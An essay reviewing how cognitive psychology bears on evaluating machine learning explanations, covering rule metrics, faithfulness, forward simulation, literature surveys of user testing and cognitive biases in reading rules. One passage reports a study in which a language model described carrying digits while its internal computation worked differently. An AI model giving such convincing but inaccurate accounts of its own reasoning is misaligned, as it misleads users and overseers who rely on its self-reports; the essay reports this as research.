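# Cognitive psychology and the evaluation of machine learning explanations for people

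## What machine learning explanations are and what it means for a person to understand one

A machine learning model is a program that developers fit to past cases so that it can make predictions about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a wild mushroom is poisonous. Some models are short enough for a person to read, but most of those in use today are far too large. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods that give people something more readable. Cognitive psychology, the experimental study of how people perceive, remember, reason and judge, is relevant because an explanation's success depends on whether its reader understands it.

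An explanation is anything shown to a person to convey why a model made a prediction or how it works in general. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use much the same definition in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, their review of how explainable AI researchers test their methods. They separate local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. They also note that some models, such as a short list of rules, serve as their own explanation, while others need a separate method to produce one after training. Explanations produced this way, called "post-hoc" explanations, can describe the model inaccurately.

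### One mushroom, five explanations

Researchers who study rule learning have long used a set of 8,124 mushroom records from a field guide to North American species. Each record lists attributes such as smell, gill colour and veil colour (the veil is a membrane over the young mushroom's gills), and is labelled poisonous or edible. Suppose a model receives a mushroom with a white veil and a foul smell and predicts "poisonous". Here are the five main forms of explanation for that prediction, with invented scores and wording.

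| Kind | What the person might see |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | IF veil is white AND odor is foul THEN mushroom is poisonous |
| Feature attribution | Starting value 0.50; foul odor +0.41; narrow gills +0.06; white veil +0.01; total for "poisonous" 0.98 |
| Counterfactual | Had this mushroom had no smell, and all else been the same, the model would have predicted "edible" |
| Example | The most similar mushroom the model has on file is this one, which also smelt foul and was poisonous |
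| Generated text | This mushroom is probably poisonous. A foul smell is a common warning sign, and the white veil fits the same picture |

A decision rule has the form IF conditions THEN class, and an algorithm finds it by searching the data for combinations of conditions that go with one class. Rules can also come from other kinds of models. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) point out in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* that a decision tree converts into one rule for each path from its root to a leaf. Researchers also extract rules from neural networks.

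A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction one way or the other. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP borrows its scores from game theory. Both belong to a family that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) calls additive, because the scores add up. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) writes the general form as

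g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where φ₀ is the starting value, φⱼ is the score of feature j, and z′ⱼ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is left out. In the table, 0.50 + 0.41 + 0.06 + 0.01 makes 0.98. The tidy sum has a price. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that displays of this sort rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, and they decline to endorse it. If a smell mattered to the model only in company with a certain gill colour, the method would still have to split the credit between the two.

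Counterfactual explanations answer the question of what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual as a statement of what the output would be if certain variables had new values and everything else stayed the same. Usually several such statements are true at once. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but the smallest change is not always the useful one, since it may involve something the applicant cannot alter. Nauta and colleagues do not count counterfactuals as a separate type of explanation because they still come as rules, text or some other format. They are right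 about the format, but it matters to the reader that counterfactuals answer a different question from other explanations.

Readers have to do more interpretation when an explanation is given by example. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) built a model for text and tables that explains its predictions this way. It places each new case in an abstract space, finds the nearest of a few dozen stored prototypes, and predicts that prototype's class. The reader sees the prototype and has to work out which similarities mattered to the prediction, so Hase and Bansal added feature scores to help.

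Generated text is the hardest kind of explanation to classify, because similar sentences can be produced in different ways. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares the main methods. In one, an attribution method picks out the most influential parts of the input, and a fixed template or a second language model turns them into a sentence. In another, the model that answers the question also writes the explanation, either after its answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it. A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell whether it is based on any measurement of the model.

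### Confidence and support

Rules usually come with two numbers. Kliegr and colleagues print the mushroom rule with a confidence of 90 per cent and a support of 5 per cent, and a small invented collection shows where such figures come from. Take N = 1,800 mushrooms, of which 100 have both a white veil and a foul smell. Of those 100, a = 90 are poisonous, as the rule predicts, and b = 10 are edible. Then

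confidence = a / (a + b) = 90 / 100 = 90 per cent

support = a / N = 90 / 1,800 = 5 per cent

Confidence is the share of matching cases for which the prediction is right, not how sure anyone feels. Support is the share of all cases that match the conditions and also have the predicted class, though some authors give it as a count, here 90. Coverage counts every case that meets the conditions, whether or not the prediction is right, here 100. Support and coverage are easy to confuse, and Kliegr and colleagues do so in an example where 100 films match a rule and its prediction is right for 80 of them. They give the support as 100, which by their own definition is the coverage.

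Both numbers are needed because confidence does not show how much evidence a rule is based on. A second rule that matched only ten mushrooms, nine of them poisonous, would also have a confidence of 90 per cent, but its support would be 0.5 per cent. If one more edible mushroom matched each rule, the first rule's confidence would fall to 90/101, about 89 per cent, and the second rule's to 9/11, about 82 per cent.

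*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives a list of rules for real mushroom records. The first rule has a single condition, foul odor, which matches 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones, so its confidence is 100 per cent and its support is about 27 per cent. Adding the white veil as a second condition could not make the rule more reliable, though it might make it look better.

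### Four properties that come apart

Fürnkranz and colleagues define three ways in which one model can be a better explanation than another. A model is more *comprehensible* if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the same task. It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by the person's prior knowledge, for instance that a higher income should not count against a loan applicant. It is more *plausible* if the person is more likely to accept it, which means finding it "generally agreed to be satisfactory or right", a phrase they take from a dictionary. An experimenter can score comprehensibility by counting errors. Plausibility is defined as a matter of opinion, so they measured it by asking people which of two rules they preferred, on a five-step scale.

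All three definitions suit a case where the rule is the model. When an explanation is separate from the model, it also needs a fourth property, *correctness*, which is how closely it matches what drives the model's prediction. Many authors call this faithfulness or fidelity. Nauta and colleagues describe it as "nothing but the truth", and stress that this means the truth about the model, which may itself be wrong about the world. Correctness is hard to measure because researchers cannot directly inspect a large model's decision process. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating those tests as an open problem because their results vary across tasks and models.

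Fürnkranz and colleagues separate the first three properties with simple models. One predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this rule without a mistake, but it contradicts what people know about weather. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is just as easy to apply and fits experience well, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation of the weather. The third case comes from a program that learned rules for the quality of living in cities. People gave high ratings to the rule that a city which has hosted the Summer Olympics offers a high quality of living. They gave low ratings to a rule that made the same prediction for cities where at least one music record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations are based. Neither rule conflicts with what people know, since rich cities tend to have studios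 and head offices, but the second does not sound like a reason for a high quality of living.

For a believable explanation that misdescribes the model, arithmetic supplies a clean example. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company looked inside its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. Asked how it had reached 95, the model produced the schoolbook account of carrying the 1. That account is easy to apply, agrees with everything a reader knows about addition, and is thoroughly convincing. It fails only on correctness. (The researchers caution that their method captures a fraction of the model's computation even on short inputs, but what it did capture was not carrying.)

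A model trained on flawed data picks up nonsensical relations, and a correct explanation of the model will show them. Nauta and colleagues warn that a reader may then blame the explanation when the fault lies in the model. An odd-looking explanation can come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and examining the explanation more closely does not reveal which.

Fürnkranz and colleagues put their three properties in order: a person must comprehend a model before checking it against what she knows, and a model that fails the check cannot be plausible. This is a reasonable description of careful readers but doubtful as a claim about people in general. Kliegr and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, concede that a person who finds a rule plausible may have misunderstood it. Usage also varies. Nauta and colleagues place plausibility under "coherence", by which they mean agreement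 with background knowledge and beliefs, so they do not separate it from justifiability. Two studies that report on "plausibility" may therefore have asked people different things.

None of the four properties is quite the same as understanding. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. Either can be shallow or deep, and the two need not occur together. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), a person may be able to replicate a process step by step without grasping what lies behind it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, therefore treat understanding as a set of abilities, such as predicting what a model will do or describing its rule. Each ability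 is evidence of understanding, but none captures all of it. This seems the most workable position because it requires researchers to name the ability that a test measured.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) judged that most claims of interpretability at the time rested on some version of knowing it when you see it. They proposed three levels of evaluation, which the field has used ever since.

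Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, has the intended users do the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, then doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to compare the improvement with how much explanations written by people would have helped, which is a demanding standard. Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can do it and the researcher can control more of the circumstances. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or sort made-up mushroom records under time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. A program might count the conditions in a rule, or delete the words that an attribution scored highest and check whether the model's prediction changes.

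Costs fall steeply from the first level of evaluation to the last, but so does the support for claims about people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functional evaluation mainly where earlier experiments with people have already shown that the type of model is interpretable, where a method is too immature to test on people, or where a study would be unethical. They argue that the claim should match the evaluation. For example, showing that a rule list is shorter does not justify claiming that people understand it better.

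Which of the three levels is best depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of correctness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject users' success at the task as a sign of correctness. In their thought experiment, a system explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would produce some of the same effect. Correctness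 therefore has to be tested computationally, while comprehensibility and plausibility have to be tested with people, and results on one are weak evidence about the others.

### Forward simulation

The most common objective test of whether people have understood a model is forward simulation. A person gets a case and predicts what the model will output for it. The right answer is the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. If a foul-smelling mushroom is in fact edible and the model calls it poisonous, the participant scores by saying "poisonous". In a variant, counterfactual simulation, the person sees one case with the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that case. (Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people propose the alteration themselves.)

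The test is easy to spoil, and Hase and Bansal list the ways. Many explanations reveal the model's answer. The attribution in the table above, for example, ends in a total of 0.98 for "poisonous", so a participant can read off the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. A participant may also ignore the model and give the true answer instead of predicting the model's. If the model is right on 90 per cent of the test cases, someone who knows mushrooms can score 90 per cent this way without learning anything about the model, so they chose test cases on which the model was right half the time, which cuts that score to 50 per cent. They required a prediction for every case, because otherwise an explanation that applies to very few cases would look better than it is. They also measured how well people predicted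 the model's answers before seeing any explanations, which no earlier study had done.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used a simpler safeguard with a language model that answered yes-or-no questions. They called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer, whatever they themselves believed. An explanation's score is participants' prediction accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, and a negative score means the explanation misled them.

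A good score shows that a person can predict the model's answers within the range of cases tested, but their picture of how the model works may still be false. Someone who believed that the model carries the 1 would predict 95 for 36 plus 59, and would keep predicting correctly as long as the model added correctly. Only sums where the model's actual method, combining an estimate with the last digit, gave a wrong answer could reveal the mistake.

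Because human participants are slow and expensive, some researchers have a language model take the test instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that these stand-ins mostly solve the original task themselves. They scored above 0.7 on several datasets where always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5, even though they were given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. They apparently tended to make the same errors as the model under study. When neutral labels replaced the class names, the best "explanation" merely revealed which label stood for which class. Explanations produced small gains in most of the tests. Such results belong with functional evaluation, whatever the test is called, because no person took part.

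### Experiments and biases

Psychologists use experiments to find out what affects people. The experimenter varies one factor, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and measures an outcome. A control group goes through the same procedure without the factor being tested, so that the difference between groups can be attributed to that factor. In a between-participants design, each person is randomly assigned to one version of the procedure, so that the groups do not differ systematically at the start. In a within-participants design, each person goes through every version and serves as their own comparison.

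The study by Baer and colleagues is a clear example of the first design. Its 200 participants learned to predict how a simulated AI sorted curves into two classes, aided by highlighting that was supposed to mark the part of the curve that determined its class. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one level of overlap between the highlighting and the part that actually determined the class: 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 test rounds without it. The researchers also preregistered the study, meaning that they put their hypotheses and analysis plan on record before collecting any data.

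Hase and Bansal compared each participant's predictions before and after seeing explanations. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. This design removes the differences between quick and slow learners, which can hide a small effect. However, everyone had more practice the second time, which may explain part of any gain.

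Psychologists use experiments of these kinds to identify a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard such as probability theory. People guessing the confidence of a rule are biased if most of them err in the same direction, but only imprecise if their errors scatter evenly around the true figure. A change in wording, display, training or procedure may reduce a bias, and psychologists call this debiasing. Kliegr and colleagues, who review twenty biases that might affect how people read rules, trace the term "cognitive bias" to the work of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s and quote an encyclopedia's definition of it as a "systematic error in judgment and decision-making common to all human beings".

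The word "error" has been in dispute since the 1990s. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that many supposed biases come from rules of thumb that work well in their usual settings but go wrong in different settings created by an experimenter or a piece of software. The mushroom data show how both sides can be partly right. A forager who throws away whatever smells foul and ignores everything else will be right about all 2,160 foul-smelling mushrooms in the records. But the mushrooms he keeps will include 1,152 poisonous ones that the next rule on the list would have caught by the colour of their gills.

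## How far apart the two research fields are, and why

Researchers who build explanation methods can neglect psychology in three ways. They can neither cite nor use its findings. They can run studies with people but skip the controls, measures and reporting that an experimental psychologist would expect. Or they can publish a method without showing its explanations to anyone. The evidence for each kind of neglect is different, and so are the likely causes, though critics tend to treat all three as a single failing.

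The complaint is older than the term "explainable AI", which dates from 2004. In 1983, in a pioneering framework for rule learning, Ryszard Michalski proposed that the descriptions a program learns should resemble the way people represent knowledge. He called this the comprehensibility postulate and cited an elementary textbook on the psychology of human learning in support. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who quote the postulate, observe that later researchers seldom did more about it than prefer simpler models. Michael Pazzani objected to that habit in 2000, writing that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that affects comprehensibility.

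The assumption that readers prefer short rules may have gone untested for so long because short rules have another advantage. A long rule can fit chance patterns in the training data and then fail on new cases. Developers who care only about accuracy therefore already have a reason to keep rules short, and they needed no extra work to accommodate the belief that readers prefer them too.

### What explainable AI papers cite

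Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, made the first well-known attempt to measure the neglect. They borrowed their argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves. They suspected that AI researchers were likewise building explanations for other AI researchers. To check, they took the 23-item reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which the organisers had compiled from community suggestions. They set aside one item, a survey of psychological research, and judged five others off topic.

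Of the 17 remaining papers, four cited relevant research on how people explain things, one described an algorithm derived from such research, eleven did neither, and one was unclear. Four papers used data from studies of human behaviour in their testing, ten did not, and the other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) misreport these findings in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They describe the 23 items as papers published at the workshop and write that none included any empirical testing, when five did, counting one that was off topic.

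The paper-by-paper scores in the appendix show that none of the four on-topic papers that tested explanations on people was among the five that used social science, though Miller and colleagues do not remark on this. One of the four introduced LIME, whose developers used their own experiments to work out how people judge explanations. Seventeen papers are too few to give a rate for a whole field, and Miller and colleagues call their survey merely illustrative, but it suggests that reading psychology and testing on people are separate habits. Suh and colleagues found something similar in a later set of 253 papers. Only 11 cited Miller and colleagues' critique, and six of those 11 had tested on people, much the same proportion as in the rest.

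A citation is also weak evidence that an author knows current research. Miller and colleagues name two theories that explainable AI papers sometimes cite, although social scientists no longer accept them as accounts of how people explain. One, from 1948, treats an explanation as a logical deduction, and the other, from 1967, treats it as a judgement about which factors vary together.

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) mapped a much larger literature. They chose 289 core papers on explanation from several disciplines, partly by keyword search and partly from their own knowledge, and collected 12,412 papers that cited them. A layout program placed two core papers closer together the more often later papers cited both. On this map, recent work on interpretable classifiers was developing mostly on its own,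 with little connection even to the explanations researchers built for expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Abdul and colleagues concluded that cognitive psychology had not strongly informed interpretable machine learning, whose researchers seemed to validate their methods mainly on standard datasets.

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, routinely test on users, yet their work on interaction design was also far from cognitive psychology. Abdul and colleagues found this curious and acknowledged that psychological theory might be hard to apply. The distances on their citation map depend on which core papers they chose, and the map can't show whether an author who cites a psychologist has used the finding.

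### How many papers test explanations on people

Two reviews give figures for testing that look impossible to reconcile: about one paper in five, and fewer than one in a hundred.

The higher figure comes from Nauta and colleagues, who searched the titles of papers at twelve major AI conferences from 2014 to 2020 and read the 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 22 per cent included a user study, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. The team did not read appendices, so it may have missed some user studies.

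Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database with the help of a librarian. Their first search looked in titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". It returned 18,254 papers. A second search kept only those whose title or abstract also contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253 papers, and the researchers read only those. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254 that the first search returned.

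The way both the numerator and the denominator were counted lowers that fraction. The search terms do not include "study", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 60 nurses" would not match, and neither would one that mentions "participants" or leaves its experiment to the body of the paper. The denominator of 18,254 includes any English-language paper, except reviews, with the right words in its abstract, whether it introduced a method, applied an old one or discussed regulation. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent, but nothing in the procedure rules out a larger error. If the rate among all 18,254 were the 22 per cent that Nauta and colleagues reported, about 4,000 papers would contain user studies, and the search would have found one in 31 of them.

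Much of the true difference probably comes from the kinds of paper counted, since a paper that only applies LIME to hospital records has no new method to test. The 0.7 per cent is therefore a minimum for a very mixed literature, and it does not support the title's claim that fewer than 1 per cent of papers validate their explanations with people. A better-supported result is that 109 of the 237 on-topic papers (46 per cent) used the language of human testing in their title or abstract but had no human evaluation.

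Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) made a third, more recent count in *Position*. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model found a user study in 11 per cent of the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

| Review | Papers counted | How the reviewers identified tests on people | Share tested |
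|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, at 12 AI conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text of every paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | Read only the 253 with certain phrases about testing | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, at 3 machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | Had a language model check each paper for a claimed user study | 11% |

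The drop from 22 to 11 per cent does not show that testing has declined, because the later count covers fewer conferences and includes studies of the internal workings of models that were never meant for ordinary users. In all three reviews, most explanation methods were published without a test on people.

### How researchers run the tests they do run

Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation, Suh and colleagues found that 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, and many recruited students to judge tools intended for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some evaluations only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical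 errors. Such questions measure plausibility at best, and comparisons with an obviously worse explanation barely measure even that.

Psychologists working in explainable AI noticed the problem. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They recommend that AI researchers report experiments as psychologists do, by describing the participants, their instructions, the procedure and the tasks, what the experimenters varied, what they measured and how, and what the control group did.

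Poor reporting also weakens the case for running user studies. Nauta and colleagues report the complaint that results from such studies are "rarely replicable or even comparable", which some researchers give as a reason to rely on computation instead.

### Why the distance persists

Computational metrics are quicker and cheaper than studies with participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on what they admit is anecdotal evidence, that this discourages machine learning researchers from running user studies. Their count is consistent with this, since 56 per cent of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, five times the share with a user study. The trend that Nauta and colleagues found fits less well. Up to 2020, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only hand-picked examples fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent.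 If metrics had been replacing user studies, that last share should have fallen. Metrics seem mostly to have replaced hand-picked examples, although they may also have kept user studies from becoming more common.

Some researchers prefer metrics to user studies on principle. People favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so participants may rate a method poorly because it accurately describes a strange model. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. And testing too early can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. These are good reasons to postpone some user studies, but they don't justify claiming that people understand the explanations without such studies.

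The evidence on publication incentives is indirect. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 per cent of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and they ask reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Comparing conferences offers a rough test, because participants cost the same wherever a researcher submits the paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to the 2025 meetings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference. They found user studies in about 19 and 20 per cent of the relevant papers, respectively, compared with 11 per cent at the machine learning conferences. They add that such studies are even more common in human-computer interaction. Reviewers' expectations could produce this pattern, but so could subject matter, since CVPR and ACL papers more often demonstrate a practical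 application.

These incentives may not be unique to explainable AI. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Suh and her co-authors work, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told the team that their fields have the same problem. A researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. If fields close to other disciplines also skip testing, distance from psychology cannot be the whole reason that explainable AI does.

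A lack of know-how probably contributes to the gap between the fields. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most of them academics. Fifteen said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. When choosing a method, 53 per cent had based their choice on ease of use or good documentation, 47 per cent on popularity, and 29 per cent on rigorous research behind the method.

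The cost of expert participants only partly explains why so few papers test explanations on people. Doctors and pilots are busy and expensive, so it is unsurprising that only 23 per cent of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found involved domain experts, or about 5 per cent of all 312 papers. But nearly four in five papers had no participants of any kind, even though lay people are much easier to find. Fürnkranz and colleagues, for example, used crowdsourcing to collect almost 3,000 judgements about rules from 390 people.

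Psychologists have contributed to the distance by mostly studying explanations that don't resemble a model's output, such as a column of feature scores. Miller and colleagues illustrate research on why-questions with a Mr Jones who opens a window because he is hot, and they recommend work on how people explain one another's behaviour through beliefs and desires. Mueller and colleagues note that much research on explanation comes from educational psychology and concerns explanations to schoolchildren. The literature also runs to several hundred articles written for other social scientists, and Miller and colleagues concede that AI researchers cannot be expected to master them. That is a fair excuse for citing little psychology, but developers then have more need to test explanations with their own participants, because results from such different materials are harder to apply to a model's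 output.

### Psychologists in the field, and research that may not need them

The two fields have had some contact. The DARPA programme asked from the start for techniques with people "in the loop", and the psychologists Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein were among those who summarised psychological theories of explanation for its computer scientists. The 2019 edition of their review added a section on AI systems that researchers had evaluated with human participants. Some of their advice reflects experience of running experiments. They point out, for example, that a typical procedure implicitly relies on participants to explain the system to themselves, so a good score may owe as much to the participant's effort as to the explanation.

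The two fields also had earlier contact. Abdul and colleagues describe the cognitive tutors of the 1990s, which were teaching programs based on a psychological model of learning called ACT. The people who built them studied how explanations help students in classrooms. Research on explaining machine learning mostly developed separately from this work.

Another defence is that some interpretability research isn't meant for lay readers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computations of a neural network, often to find out how it works rather than to help anyone use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods presented as useful to some group of people, and exempt research whose main goal is to understand models scientifically. Suh and colleagues would also excuse work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, since experts can check the discovery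 directly, but they think such papers are a small minority.

The exemption is reasonable, and it may cover more papers than Suh and colleagues suppose. Mechanistic interpretability made up 19 per cent of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted. But the exemption cannot explain the shortage of user studies. Even if all of those mechanistic interpretability papers were exempt and none contained a user study, removing them would raise the share with user studies from 11 per cent to only about 14.

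This research still needs testing, even if it is exempt from user studies. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes judging it by whether its claims can be refuted, can be reproduced by others and predict what a model will do. None of the four families of methods it examines meets all three standards. Scientists can also find an explanation convincing for bad reasons. A 2026 review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore recommends using forward simulation to test explanations of a model's parts, with a no-explanation baseline. The review warns that expertise can confound the results, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a specialist in the subject, and vice versa.

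### Signs of change in 2025 and 2026

The two fields have moved closest together in their citations. Suh and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues' 2017 critique gained roughly 15 citations between 2018 and 2019 and about 100 between 2023 and 2024, though the number of papers that could cite it also grew. Tim Miller's longer review of the social sciences, published in 2019, has become a standard reference. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) devotes a section to the human sciences, and *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes researchers as increasingly building on social science.

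A few recent papers do more than cite psychology. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) applies a psychological theory of when people want information to the question of when they want an explanation. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built computational models of the strategies people use to read feature scores, and compared the models with people's decisions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also models how people understand explanations, and cites John Anderson's theory of the mind, which grew out of the ACT work behind the cognitive tutors.

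User studies have multiplied. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 82 suitable papers, 80 of them from 2019 or later. Baer and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper, *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, which analysed 607 papers with user studies. But the number of explanation methods has also grown. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still calls human evaluation underused, and cites a finding that 97 per cent of the papers in one review presented explanations as serving users while most had no user study. It also reports that 5 per cent of 381 papers focused on evaluation, but this seems to be the 2018 count that Nauta and colleagues had already treated as out of date.

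The share of new papers that include a user study has not visibly risen. It stayed between 9 and 11 per cent at the six conferences from 2023 to 2025 that Moshkovitz and colleagues covered. The share that simulated a user study by computer was between 2 and 5 per cent at the first five conferences and 6 per cent at the most recent, ICLR 2025. At ACL 2025 it reached 14 per cent.

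## The argument for carrying psychological findings over to explanations

Most experiments on cognitive bias had nothing to do with machine learning, so applying their results to explanations means arguing by analogy. Tomáš Kliegr and colleagues attempted this systematically for decision rules in a review of twenty biases, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They concentrated on single rules because a researcher can add or remove one condition and see what difference it makes. For each bias, they describe an experiment that demonstrated it, suggest how it might affect someone reading a rule, and look for a remedy.

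### Twenty biases and the parts of a rule

One handbook that Kliegr and colleagues consulted covers 24 cognitive biases, and another book covers 51. Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, report over 180 documented forms and warn that peer-reviewed studies have not validated them all. Kliegr and colleagues looked for biases that a property of a rule could trigger, changing how plausible the rule seems. They considered seven properties: the rule's length, its confidence and support, the order of conditions and rules, how specific and predictive each condition is, the connectives (and, or, not), missing values, and conflicts between rules. They relied on judgement to make the final selection, which includes some rules of thumb that are not errors in themselves but can lead to them.

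The review sorts the biases by the part of a rule that they affect. The table gives two examples for each part.

| Part of the rule | Bias | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Single condition | Recognition heuristic | Favour a rule because it contains a familiar name |
| Single condition | Negativity bias | Pay more attention to "foul" than to a neutral word |
| Connective | Misunderstanding of "and" | Take "A and B" to mean all the As plus all the Bs |
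| Connective | Confusion of the inverse | Mistake the share of foul-smelling mushrooms that are poisonous for the share of poisonous mushrooms that smell foul |
| Whole rule | Availability heuristic | Believe a rule because matching cases come easily to mind |
| Whole rule | Insensitivity to sample size | Trust a high confidence that comes from very few cases |
| Set of rules | Reiteration effect | Come to believe a pattern because several overlapping rules repeat it |
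| Set of rules | Contrast effect | Think better of a mediocre rule when worse ones appear beside it |

### One film rule, five biases

To show several biases at work together, Kliegr and colleagues invented a rule for predicting whether a film will get a good rating, and gave it a confidence of 100 per cent and a support of 1 per cent:

IF year is 2006 AND genre is drama AND director is John Smith THEN rating is good

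The year comes first, so the primacy effect may lead a reader to give it more weight than the other conditions, although the algorithm may have listed them in an arbitrary order. This could make the rule more or less convincing, depending on what the reader thinks of 2006. The genre may be a poor guide to a film's quality, but the reader may still count the extra condition in the rule's favour because of information bias, a tendency to value information even when it is irrelevant.

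Readers can also misunderstand the word "and". The rule covers only films that are from 2006, are dramas and are by John Smith, but a reader who takes "and" to join groups together will think it covers every film that meets at least one of these conditions.

The reader has never heard of the director. People tend to prefer known risks to unknown ones (ambiguity aversion), so his name may arouse distrust, even though unfamiliarity is no evidence that his films are bad. Finally, a confidence of 100 per cent looks unbeatable, and the reader may overlook the support of 1 per cent, which is two films in a database of 200.

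The suggested remedies are to show how much each condition matters, write "and also" between full statements, say who the director is, and give counts alongside the percentages. This hypothetical example is meant to show where the biases might enter.

### Ten recommendations for designers

The review ends with ten recommendations for people who write rule-learning software. The first three concern how to present a single rule. Designers should word "and" and "if … then" so that readers can't misread them, and avoid "not", which takes more effort to process. They should explain what each condition means and how predictive it is, put the strongest conditions first, and check for words with negative overtones. They should give confidence and support as numbers, preferably with a margin of error, instead of using phrases such as "strong relationship".

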